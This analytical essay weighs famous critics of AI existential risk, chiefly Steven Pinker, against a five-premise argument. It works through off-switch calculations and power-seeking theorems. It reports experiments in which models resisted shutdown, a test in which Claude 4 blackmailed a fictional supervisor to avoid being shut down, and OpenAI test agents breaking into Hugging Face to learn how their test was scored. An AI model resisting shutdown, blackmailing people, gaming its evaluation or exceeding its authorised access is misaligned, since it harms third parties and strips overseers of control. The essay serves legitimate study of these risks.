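# Famous Public Intellectuals Who Rejected AI Existential Risk, and How Well Their Objections Hold

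## What warnings were these critics answering?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or drastically and permanently damage humanity's prospects. Computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies have warned of it since about 2014. Over the same years, several famous people from other fields, including a psychologist, a science-fiction writer and an economist, told large audiences that the fear is mistaken or that it draws attention away from more justified fears.

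The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual definition. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies the term to any risk that threatens the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A world in which everyone survives under a permanent tyranny would therefore also qualify. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found the notion still not completely clear and surveyed several rival definitions. The famous critics mostly answer the simplest version, that AI will kill everyone.

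That worry is older than the current debate. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs an even cleverer one, and so on. Good found it curious that people seldom made the point outside science fiction.

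### How the warnings became famous

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom argued that such a system would be very hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August.

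Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers on August 3, 2014. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced his posts, in which he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and hoped that humans were not merely the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In October, he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", according to *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). He also asked for international regulation, but that request got less attention than the remark about the demon.

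The physicist Stephen Hawking followed with a warning in December. When an interviewer asked about the new software that helped him speak, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The BBC reported his answer in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot, who thought that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time".

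In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, released an open letter signed by more than 150 people, including Hawking and Musk. The letter was far milder than Hawking's and Musk's interviews. The signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and they asked for research on how to make AI systems robust and ensure they do what people want. Max Tegmark, a physicist who circulated the letter, wanted common ground between those who feared superintelligence and researchers such as Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided media coverage was maligning their field.

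None of the three most famous people warning about AI in 2014 was an AI researcher. Bostrom was a philosopher, Hawking a physicist and Musk an entrepreneur, so a skeptic could fairly say that people who did not build AI were frightening the public about it. That reply became much harder to make on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement gave no argument or probability, so people with quite different views could sign it.

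The warnings resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which drew some 24 million views, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others in the field backed him. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, though he called the risk from existing models low.

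The critics' texts are still in print, but the critics now face different opponents. An essay written in 2014 or 2017 to answer Musk does not necessarily answer Hinton or Christiano. But what insiders believe is testimony, which gives an outsider a reason to examine their argument without showing that the argument is sound.

### The argument in five premises

Proponents put the case in different ways, but most versions rest on five premises:

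1. AI may come to exceed humans at the tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers.
2. Capability does not fix goals. A very capable system need not have humane aims.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to stay in operation and gain resources.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably instill the goals they intend.
5. People may fail to correct a system in time.

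If all five hold, there is a real chance that a system with goals nobody intended permanently takes control of the future from humanity. This argument covers only loss of control, so a critic can reject it and still worry a great deal about other dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

**Premise 1** is about what a system can do, not what it feels, and strictly it does not require superintelligence. A machine that beat everyone at research, persuasion and hacking would have the abilities that matter even if it couldn't do plumbing. Supporters point out that humans dominate other animals because of what their brains can do, and that brains face limits computers do not. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles in that time, and anyone with enough hardware can copy a program. The premise would be more alarming if a machine redesigned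 itself faster and faster, as Hawking pictured, but a slow climb past human ability would also satisfy it.

**Premise 2** is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks the reader to picture intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph where nearly every point is a possible agent. An AI's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

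Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them. Bostrom does not need to deny this, since an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever else moral insight requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, and his skill at planning is what matters for predicting what he will do.

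The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though both its supporters and its critics sometimes take it to be a stronger claim. It doesn't cover which combinations engineers will actually build, so the argument needs premise 4 to get from "a clever machine could have terrible goals" to "this one might".

**Premise 3** is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because it would then stop working toward the original one. Resources help with almost any goal, and a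 machine might use the resources humans live on for something else.

Bostrom makes clear that this premise doesn't assume machines have emotions. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier written of basic AI "drives", a word Bostrom finds unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge like hunger. He notes that people have an instrumental reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. He also qualifies the thesis more than popular accounts do. In his account, convergent subgoals are those that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue in a wide range of situations, and he lists cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for instance to become a partner others can trust.

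**Premise 4** concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Bostrom thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than a human-like set of values. Goals that sound fine can also go wrong when a system follows them literally. Pasick relays the example of an AI that is told to maximize human happiness and settles on giving people steady doses of heroin.

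Those are thought experiments, but by 2026 real systems had provided some support for premise 4, that developers cannot reliably get a model to do what they mean. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), an overview from a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports that advanced models violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked real companies. In controlled simulations, models reportedly tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who meant to shut them down. A simulation that leaves a model few options is weaker evidence than unprompted behavior in the world would be, and none of these systems came near to taking over anything. But premise 4 doesn't require a takeover, and no developer meant for its model to attack an outside company.

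**Premise 5** is about people, who might miss the problem, fail to agree on a response, or decline to act because a rival company or country will not. A capable system might also hide its aims until nobody could stop it. In July 2026, people caught a problem late, but nothing irreversible followed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that someone had hacked it. OpenAI then found that its own test agents had done the hacking and that it had not noticed at the time. For the premise to hold, people would have to respond too late to prevent irreversible harm, and how likely that is depends heavily on how capable the system is.

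### How much an objection has to do

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability of all five is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a critic persuades this person to lower one premise to 60%, the total falls to about 25%. If the critic gets that premise down to 10%, the total falls to about 4%. The inputs are invented, but the arithmetic shows why it matters which premise an objection targets and how much it lowers that premise's probability. A strong objection to one premise can reduce the total more than mild doubts about all five.

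A four percent risk is still large if the outcome is the death of everyone. Bostrom extends this reasoning to future generations. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives about a century, then there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. This result requires counting people who may never exist as fully as people alive now, and many readers will reject that assumption. But a risk of a few percent is serious even if we count only the eight billion people alive today.

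Bostrom has a better point about confident low estimates. Suppose a skeptic's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. A critic who calls the risk negligible therefore needs an argument that is very unlikely to be wrong, not just a plausible one. The same uncertainty applies to the proponents' argument, which could be mistaken at any of its five steps.

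### Who counts as an outside critic

In this report, an outside critic is a public figure whose fame comes from a field other than AI research and who rejects or discounts AI existential risk. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom journalists often mention alongside such critics, do not fit this definition. Mitchell is a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s. LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and was chief AI scientist at Meta; The Decoder noted that he was not among the 2023 signatories. He considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and, as quoted by TVW, sees "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Both can draw on technical knowledge that a novelist or an economist lacks.

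How much that matters depends on the premise. Engineers probably know best whether developers can instill the goals they intend. Whether intelligence brings good values is an old question in philosophy, and an economist may well know more than a programmer about whether institutions correct their mistakes in time. The table lists the main outside critics with one central text each. Several wrote about the subject more than once and did not always take the same position.

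| Critic | Field | Key text | Year | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Searle | Philosophy | "What Your Computer Can't Know" | 2014 | Premises 1 and 3: computers have no real intelligence or motives |
| Kevin Kelly | Technology journalism | "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" | 2017 | Premise 1: intelligence is not a single scale |
| Ted Chiang | Science fiction | "Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear" | 2017 | Premise 2: real intelligence would include insight into one's own goals |
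| Steven Pinker | Psychology | *Enlightenment Now* | 2018 | Mainly premise 3, also 4 and 5: intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and engineers build in safeguards |
| Tyler Cowen | Economics | "Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History" | 2023 | No single premise: nobody can forecast so far ahead with confidence |
| Jaron Lanier | Virtual reality, essays | "There Is No A.I." | 2023 | Premise 3: AI is a tool that people use, with no aims of its own |
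| Daniel Dennett | Philosophy | "The Problem With Counterfeit People" | 2023 | No premise outright: AI that passes for human is the more urgent danger |

Dennett fits least easily among these critics. In May 2023 he published the essay in the table and signed the extinction statement. He belongs among them because of what he prioritized, but he cannot be cited as someone who thought the risk of extinction was nonsense.

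## Does fear of AI takeover project alpha-male psychology onto machines?

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and the author of popular books on language and human nature, thinks people who fear an AI takeover have mistaken a trait of certain primates for a trait of intelligence. He made this objection in 2015, when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think.

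### Pinker's argument

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation, which implies that a machine could in principle match or surpass the human mind. He doubts that anyone will ever have enough economic reason to build such a machine. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes some people's desire to dominate others to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". Because computers are designed and do not evolve by competing for mates, he argues that they need not want power over anyone, and that writers who expect clever robots to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology"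 onto machines.

He found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or rule over civilization. In a Big Think video, he said that a highly advanced form of intelligence without megalomania already exists, and "they're called women".

Pinker's argument changed little as he repeated it. *We're told to fear robots* (2018), a passage from his book *Enlightenment Now* that ran in Popular Science, compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Pinker wrote that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat, and that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated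 Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in a later essay collection, uses nearly the same sentence about complex systems, with "megalomaniacs" in place of the conquistadors.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, soon took up the argument in his *Scientific American* column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). He quoted both the alpha-male line and the female one to argue that doomsday scenarios rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. He also argued that a catastrophe would need a long chain of events, any of which might not happen; that AI had developed slowly enough for people to add checks at each stage; and that a computer would need emotions to "want" something.

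In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued from biology that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination "than horns do". Intelligence evolved in animals, they wrote, because it helped them survive and reproduce, and those aims sit deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest creatures. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems had no need for a survival instinct. They also pointed to Asian elephants, another intelligent species. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, which suggested to them that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

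*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, spells out an odd consequence of this reassurance: clever aliens might threaten us because they would have evolved, but clever machines that we built would not. That depends on a clear distinction between evolving a mind and designing one. Developers train a modern language model to predict enormous quantities of text rather than writing its behavior line by line, and humans with evolved drives wrote that text. A model could learn to imitate ambition or fear of death from it, much as it learns grammar. Imitating a drive is not the same as having an evolved one, but the fact that machines are designed is less reassuring than it seemed in 2015.

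### Where Pinker agrees with the people he criticizes

Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is the orthogonality thesis, or premise 2 of the argument for AI existential risk. He acknowledged this in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell, a leading computer scientist, where he called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to David Hume's distinction between what we want and how we reason about getting it. His shmoo, like Bostrom's counter of sand grains, is a mind with great ability and a peculiar purpose.

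But if intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, it doesn't bring kindness either. Pinker's answer, also given in the conversation, is that people who need to persuade others, or whose interests depend on how others treat them, can't get away with insisting that only their own interests count. Reason therefore pushes us some way toward the Golden Rule. This is a respectable argument in moral philosophy, and it may explain a good deal of human decency. But it relies on mutual dependence, and a machine powerful enough to take over would depend on people much less than we depend on each other.

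The disagreement is therefore over premise 3, instrumental convergence, which does not require a wish to dominate. A woman with no interest in ruling anybody would still resist being killed, and she would probably keep some savings. Female elephants look for food and water. Pinker's examples show that intelligence can exist without a love of power, but they do not show that it can exist without reasons to survive and gather resources. Critics were still challenging him on this point in autumn 2026, when he was also exchanging public letters about AI risk with the blogger Scott Alexander. The podcaster Liron Shapira called one segment of his show "Pinker vs. Instrumental Convergence".

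When Shermer expanded his case into a longer article for *Skeptic*, Émile Torres, who writes on existential risk, gave the basic reply in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). Torres said that no serious expert was worried about an evil or alpha-male machine, and that the worry was about machines with goals that differ from ours. People who build a suburb on top of an ant colony don't hate ants, but they want houses and have bulldozers. In reply to Shermer's point about emotions, Torres said that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open by a shoe will wreck a city without feeling anything.

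That refutes the charge that everyone who fears AI imagines a robot tyrant, but it does less to show that the danger is real. The ant analogy starts with a builder vastly more powerful than the ants who places no value on them, so it assumes premises 1 and 4. Someone who doubts that machines will become that powerful, or who expects developers to make them care about us, can accept the whole story about the suburb without fearing AI.

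### Why would a machine disable its own off switch?

In his 2015 answer, Pinker asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its built-in safeguards, and replied, "Why would it want to?" A small calculation gives one possible reason.

Suppose a machine has a single task, and finishing it is worth 100 points. There is a 10% chance that somebody switches the machine off first, in which case it scores nothing. The machine can disable the switch, but doing so costs 1 point. Its expected scores are:

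- **Leave the switch alone:** 0.9 × 100 = 90
- **Disable the switch:** 100 − 1 = 99

A machine that picks the higher expected score disables the switch. Nobody gave it a fear of death or a desire for control, and survival earns it no points. In general, disabling the switch gives the higher expected score whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* is the number of points for finishing the task and *c* is the number of points lost by disabling the switch. Here *p* × *V* is 10 and *c* is 1.

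Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who debated Pinker in 2020 and co-wrote a standard AI textbook, used a coffee robot to make this point against LeCun and Zador in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. In Russell's toy problem, a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the robot off, because pressing it carries no penalty. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said it involved no hatred or survival instinct.

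LeCun and Zador objected to the numbers rather than the mathematics. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, so in effect *V* drops to zero. In the example above, the robot no longer gains by disabling the switch once the rest of the task is worth less than 10 points. Zador thought that attacking people would be seriously risky for a robot, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. That risk raises *c*, and if *c* exceeds 10 points, the robot scores higher by leaving the switch alone.

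LeCun mainly replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out terms that penalize dangerous behavior, as if they had built a car without brakes. A penalty does work in the example if disabling the switch loses the machine more than 9 extra points, because its score then falls below 90 and it complies. Russell doubted that designers could list every penalty they would need. A machine that loses points for disabling its switch might instead talk the person out of pressing it, or copy itself to another computer, if nobody had penalized those actions. A fixed penalty also matters less when the task is worth more. If the task is worth 10,000 points, a 10% chance of shutdown loses the machine 1,000 points on average, so a penalty of 15 makes hardly any difference.

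Making the machine uncertain about whether its task is what people want can also reverse the result, without a list of bad actions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in the off-switch game, where a machine must decide whether to let a person turn it off. Suppose the machine estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 100 points to the person and a 10% chance that the plan would do 500 points of harm. The person can tell which is true and presses the switch only if the plan is harmful. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 90, because it gets 100 points nine times in ten and nothing when the person stops it. If it disables the switch, it carries out the plan even if the plan is harmful, and its expected score is 90 − 50 − 1 = 39.

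| Version of the example | Leave the switch | Disable it | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task worth 100, 10% chance of shutdown, cost 1 | 90 | 99 | Disable |
| The same, with a penalty of 15 | 90 | 84 | Leave |
| Only 5 points' worth of the task remains, no penalty | 4.5 | 4 | Leave |
| Task worth 10,000, with a penalty of 15 | 9,000 | 9,984 | Disable |
| Person stops only a plan that would do 500 points of harm | 90 | 39 | Leave |

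The chance of shutdown is 10% in both the first and the last row, but in the last row a press of the switch gives the machine information about its plan. Even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, with these numbers the machine does better to leave the switch alone unless it thinks more than 85% of presses would be errors. A machine that is certain it knows what people want, however, learns nothing from the switch, so the first row applies again. A solution based on uncertainty therefore requires engineers to build a machine with the right kind of doubt and keep it that way, which is a version of the alignment problem in premise 4.

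Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the 2019 exchange, thought the disagreement was about whether people could handle that problem. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of handling it, but that Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's existence.

### Pinker against Russell

When Pinker and Russell talked in June 2020, Pinker raised the survival argument himself and called it fallacious. He said his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down. A honeybee stings an intruder and dies because evolution programmed it to protect the colony, not itself. He concluded that it is not true by definition that an intelligent system must maximize its own power or survival.

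He is right about that, but the proponents' premise is weaker than the one he attacked. Under instrumental convergence, survival is useful for many goals in many situations, but dying can sometimes be more useful. An iPhone does not make plans to achieve a goal, so it has no use for subgoals. The bee does act for a purpose, but its death serves that purpose. If it could protect the colony only by staying alive, its programming would favor staying alive.

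Russell called the will to dominate a straw man, saying he knew of no serious thinker on existential risk who believed machines would have one. He was concerned about what he called the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. Pinker replied that the frightening stories all involve a machine with one goal, such as curing cancer regardless of the harm it causes, and that nobody builds even a car that way. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes and a muffler. He called a super-optimizer with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

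Russell called the number of goals a "red herring". A machine with a thousand goals still has to weigh them against each other, so in effect it has one ranking of possible futures. If the designers have left out something people value, the machine will be willing to sacrifice it. Russell's example was the color of the sky, which no list of human values mentions because no one is proposing to change it. Yet many people would be upset to wake up under an orange sky with pink stripes. Optimizers tend to push such omitted variables to extreme values whenever that gains them a little more of what is on the list.

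Pinker's claim that a single-minded machine would be stupid also fits badly with his own definition of intelligence. In 2015 he defined it as skill in finding means to a goal, with the goal coming from outside the intelligence itself. By that definition, a machine could pursue one terrible goal with great intelligence. To rule this out, he has to make good judgment about goals part of intelligence, but his alpha-male argument relies on keeping the two separate. Russell similarly complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

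Pinker had a better argument when he and Russell discussed testing. He said he would "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that billions of test cases had failed to catch an error in how Intel's Pentium chip did arithmetic, and that checking how a superhuman system would affect the whole world is much harder. Pinker replied that if people are too chaotic and the physical world too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, a machine will also struggle to foresee everything people might do to stop it. This is a fair objection to any scenario in which the AI's plans work perfectly, but it is an objection to premise 1 and is unrelated to alpha-male psychology.

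Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer than their argument might suggest. Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings and a strong response to them. He thought people had to discuss the ways AI could fail in order to prevent them, as nuclear engineers do. Pinker thought this discussion drew talented people away from climate change and pandemics, and that the same reasoning could justify a program against toxic killer gerbils. Russell asked whether Pinker would dismiss the gerbils if companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them.

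### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee robot is one example, with numbers chosen to make a point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and four other computer scientists examined whether most goals would lead to the same result. They had the skeptics in mind, citing Pinker and the essay by LeCun and Zador for the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines like people. They proved that in many simple worlds, most goals do make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open.

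They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in an "off" state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in gets 2/3 on average, because it takes the better of two random draws. With nine states to choose from, it gets 9/10.

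The proof works by swapping the rewards of two states. If a reward function makes "off" the best place to end up, swapping its reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes that other state the best. If an agent can end up in any of ten such states, including "off", and we shuffle the ten rewards in every possible way, "off" comes out best in only one shuffle out of ten. A patient agent that maximizes its average reward will therefore avoid being switched off under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game *Pac-Man*. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, but a living player can still reach thousands of others. So most reward functions favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

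This is a good answer to the charge of projection, since the mathematics contains no psychology. It also improves on the 2019 debate, which Turner thought had confused matters. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given what we know about the environment and the agent's likely goals.

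But the theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states. Real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal, and they seldom observe everything that matters in their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to extend to such systems but had not proved it. "Most reward functions" also means most of the possible ones, counted equally. Developers choose reward functions with some care, so a result about most of them tells us little about the ones developers use. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over the world. The researchers conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense, but acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

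The philosopher David Thorstad examines these gaps further in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which considers a later result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assumed that training leaves an agent equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training data. On that assumption, experience gives the agent no guidance in a new situation. Thorstad replies that a model trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. Today's models learn general ideas such as theft, so they could also learn that they should honor requests to shut down.

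Thorstad argues more generally that staying on may help an agent with one of its aims while hurting another, such as respect for what people want. The situations that matter most for existential risk are ones where the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, which would ruin a great many goals. To conclude that an agent would resist shutdown even then, a proponent has to assume that the agent cares little about human welfare or that something else outweighs that concern. Thorstad thinks proponents have not defended this assumption well enough. He gives his dog as an example. The dog doesn't always obey, he writes, "but he will not eat me", and it drops disgusting things when told to, even though it would rather eat them.

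The dog is an optimistic example, since people have bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years. Still, Thorstad has identified how premise 3 depends on premise 4. Some real concern for people will often outweigh a system's reasons to stay on, so the theorems become much more worrying if developers cannot reliably instill that concern.

Engineers can also try to remove the incentive directly. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they operate. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button that extended the game. An ordinary agent presses the button whenever extra time means extra coins. The neutral agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect as many coins as possible in either one. They had no preference for a longer game, but they also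 passed up coins they could easily have collected.

### What happened when researchers tried to shut models down

Until 2025, both sides were mostly arguing about hypothetical machines. Pinker pointed out in *Enlightenment Now* that no program had made a move toward taking over the lab. Experiments have since tested part of the question on real models, and Thorstad reviews the most thorough of them, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues.

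Researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

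The models had been told to finish the problems but not that shutdown mattered more, so the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 but stayed at 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers specified that the model should allow shutdown even if it could not finish its work, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate dropped to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others.

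In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were still ambiguous. When the team told three leading models exactly how to bring about the shutdown, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that feared death would presumably have resisted more after hearing that. This suggests that the models had been trying to finish their assigned work and did not care much about their own survival, as Pinker would expect. But a model that gets around a shutdown to finish a task is also a small example of premise 3. The results fit instrumental convergence as well as they fit confusion about which instruction took priority.

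Thorstad is cautious about the result, which comes from one experiment with one task and only a few math problems at stake. Once the instructions were clearer, most of the resistance came from a single model, and he thinks the results for the other twelve may even count against widespread resistance. He grants that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. But the experiment does not show that they would resist when their actions were leading to a catastrophe and people were urgently telling them to stop.

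Anthropic's tests from the same year gave models more opportunity to behave badly. In the best-known one, as Thorstad recounts it, Claude 4 could work out from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on models from other companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to writing about AI, reproduces text from Anthropic's account. In that account, models from every major provider in the tests showed at least some willingness to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. The harm included blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios the models took actions that could have led to someone's death.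 Anthropic called this behavior "agentic misalignment".

The obvious objection is that the researchers' scenario resembled a thriller. It included a secret affair and a deadline, which practically invited the model to connect them, and a model trained on human fiction has learned how such plots go. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real-world cases. It also attributed the behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning", and Pinker could fairly ask whether that description reads too much human psychology into the output. But it makes little difference to the recipient of a blackmail email whether the model wanted to survive or was completing a familiar story. The tests show that ordinary safety training did not reliably prevent harmful actions in situations like these. They don't establish how often such situations arise outside the laboratory, or whether a model could carry out such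 a plan against people trying to stop it.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test, not in a fictional scenario that researchers had written to see what a model would do. The following month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring system worked, rather than stealing the answers.

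According to METR's finding, the agents appear to have broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, because something there would help them understand their test. This mundane motive supports Pinker's critics. It is close to what premise 3 predicts, since a limited goal led to an attempt to gain unauthorized access. Pinker was right that AI need not have a lust for power, but agents can break into a company's systems without one.

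The incident is weaker evidence about takeover. The test measured hacking ability, so its designers had told the agents to break into computers, and the agents' mistake was partly about where to stop. Finding out how a test is scored is also a goal an agent can complete, like LeCun's cup of coffee. To take permanent control from humanity, a system would need aims that kept giving it reasons to gain more power, and it would have to keep succeeding after people noticed and began to fight back.

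## What else has Steven Pinker argued, and what did his 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander settle?

Pinker's case against AI doom does not rest only on his objection that people imagine machines as alpha males. In *Enlightenment Now* he also argued that a brilliant machine would not misread its orders, that engineers make technology safer as they gain experience with it, and that constant warnings of doom do harm of their own. The first two arguments bear on premises 4 and 5, which concern whether developers can instill the goals they intend and whether people will correct a system in time. The third bears on none of the premises, because a warning can do harm and still be true.

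### Would a brilliant machine misread an order?

In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity as a side effect. Pinker thinks such stories need people and machines to be both brilliant and stupid. The engineers are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine, but they give it control of the world without testing it. The machine can't work out what a person who asks for paperclips wants, even though it can rearrange matter and rewire brains. Pinker compared it to a robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "kill the light" and shoots the lamp. He considers understanding what a speaker means part of intelligence, so he thinks engineers could not build a brilliant machine and forget to include it.

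Pinker was largely right about comprehension. Any leading chatbot can now interpret "kill the light" correctly, and it would probably respond to a request for a trillion paperclips with a few questions before placing an order.

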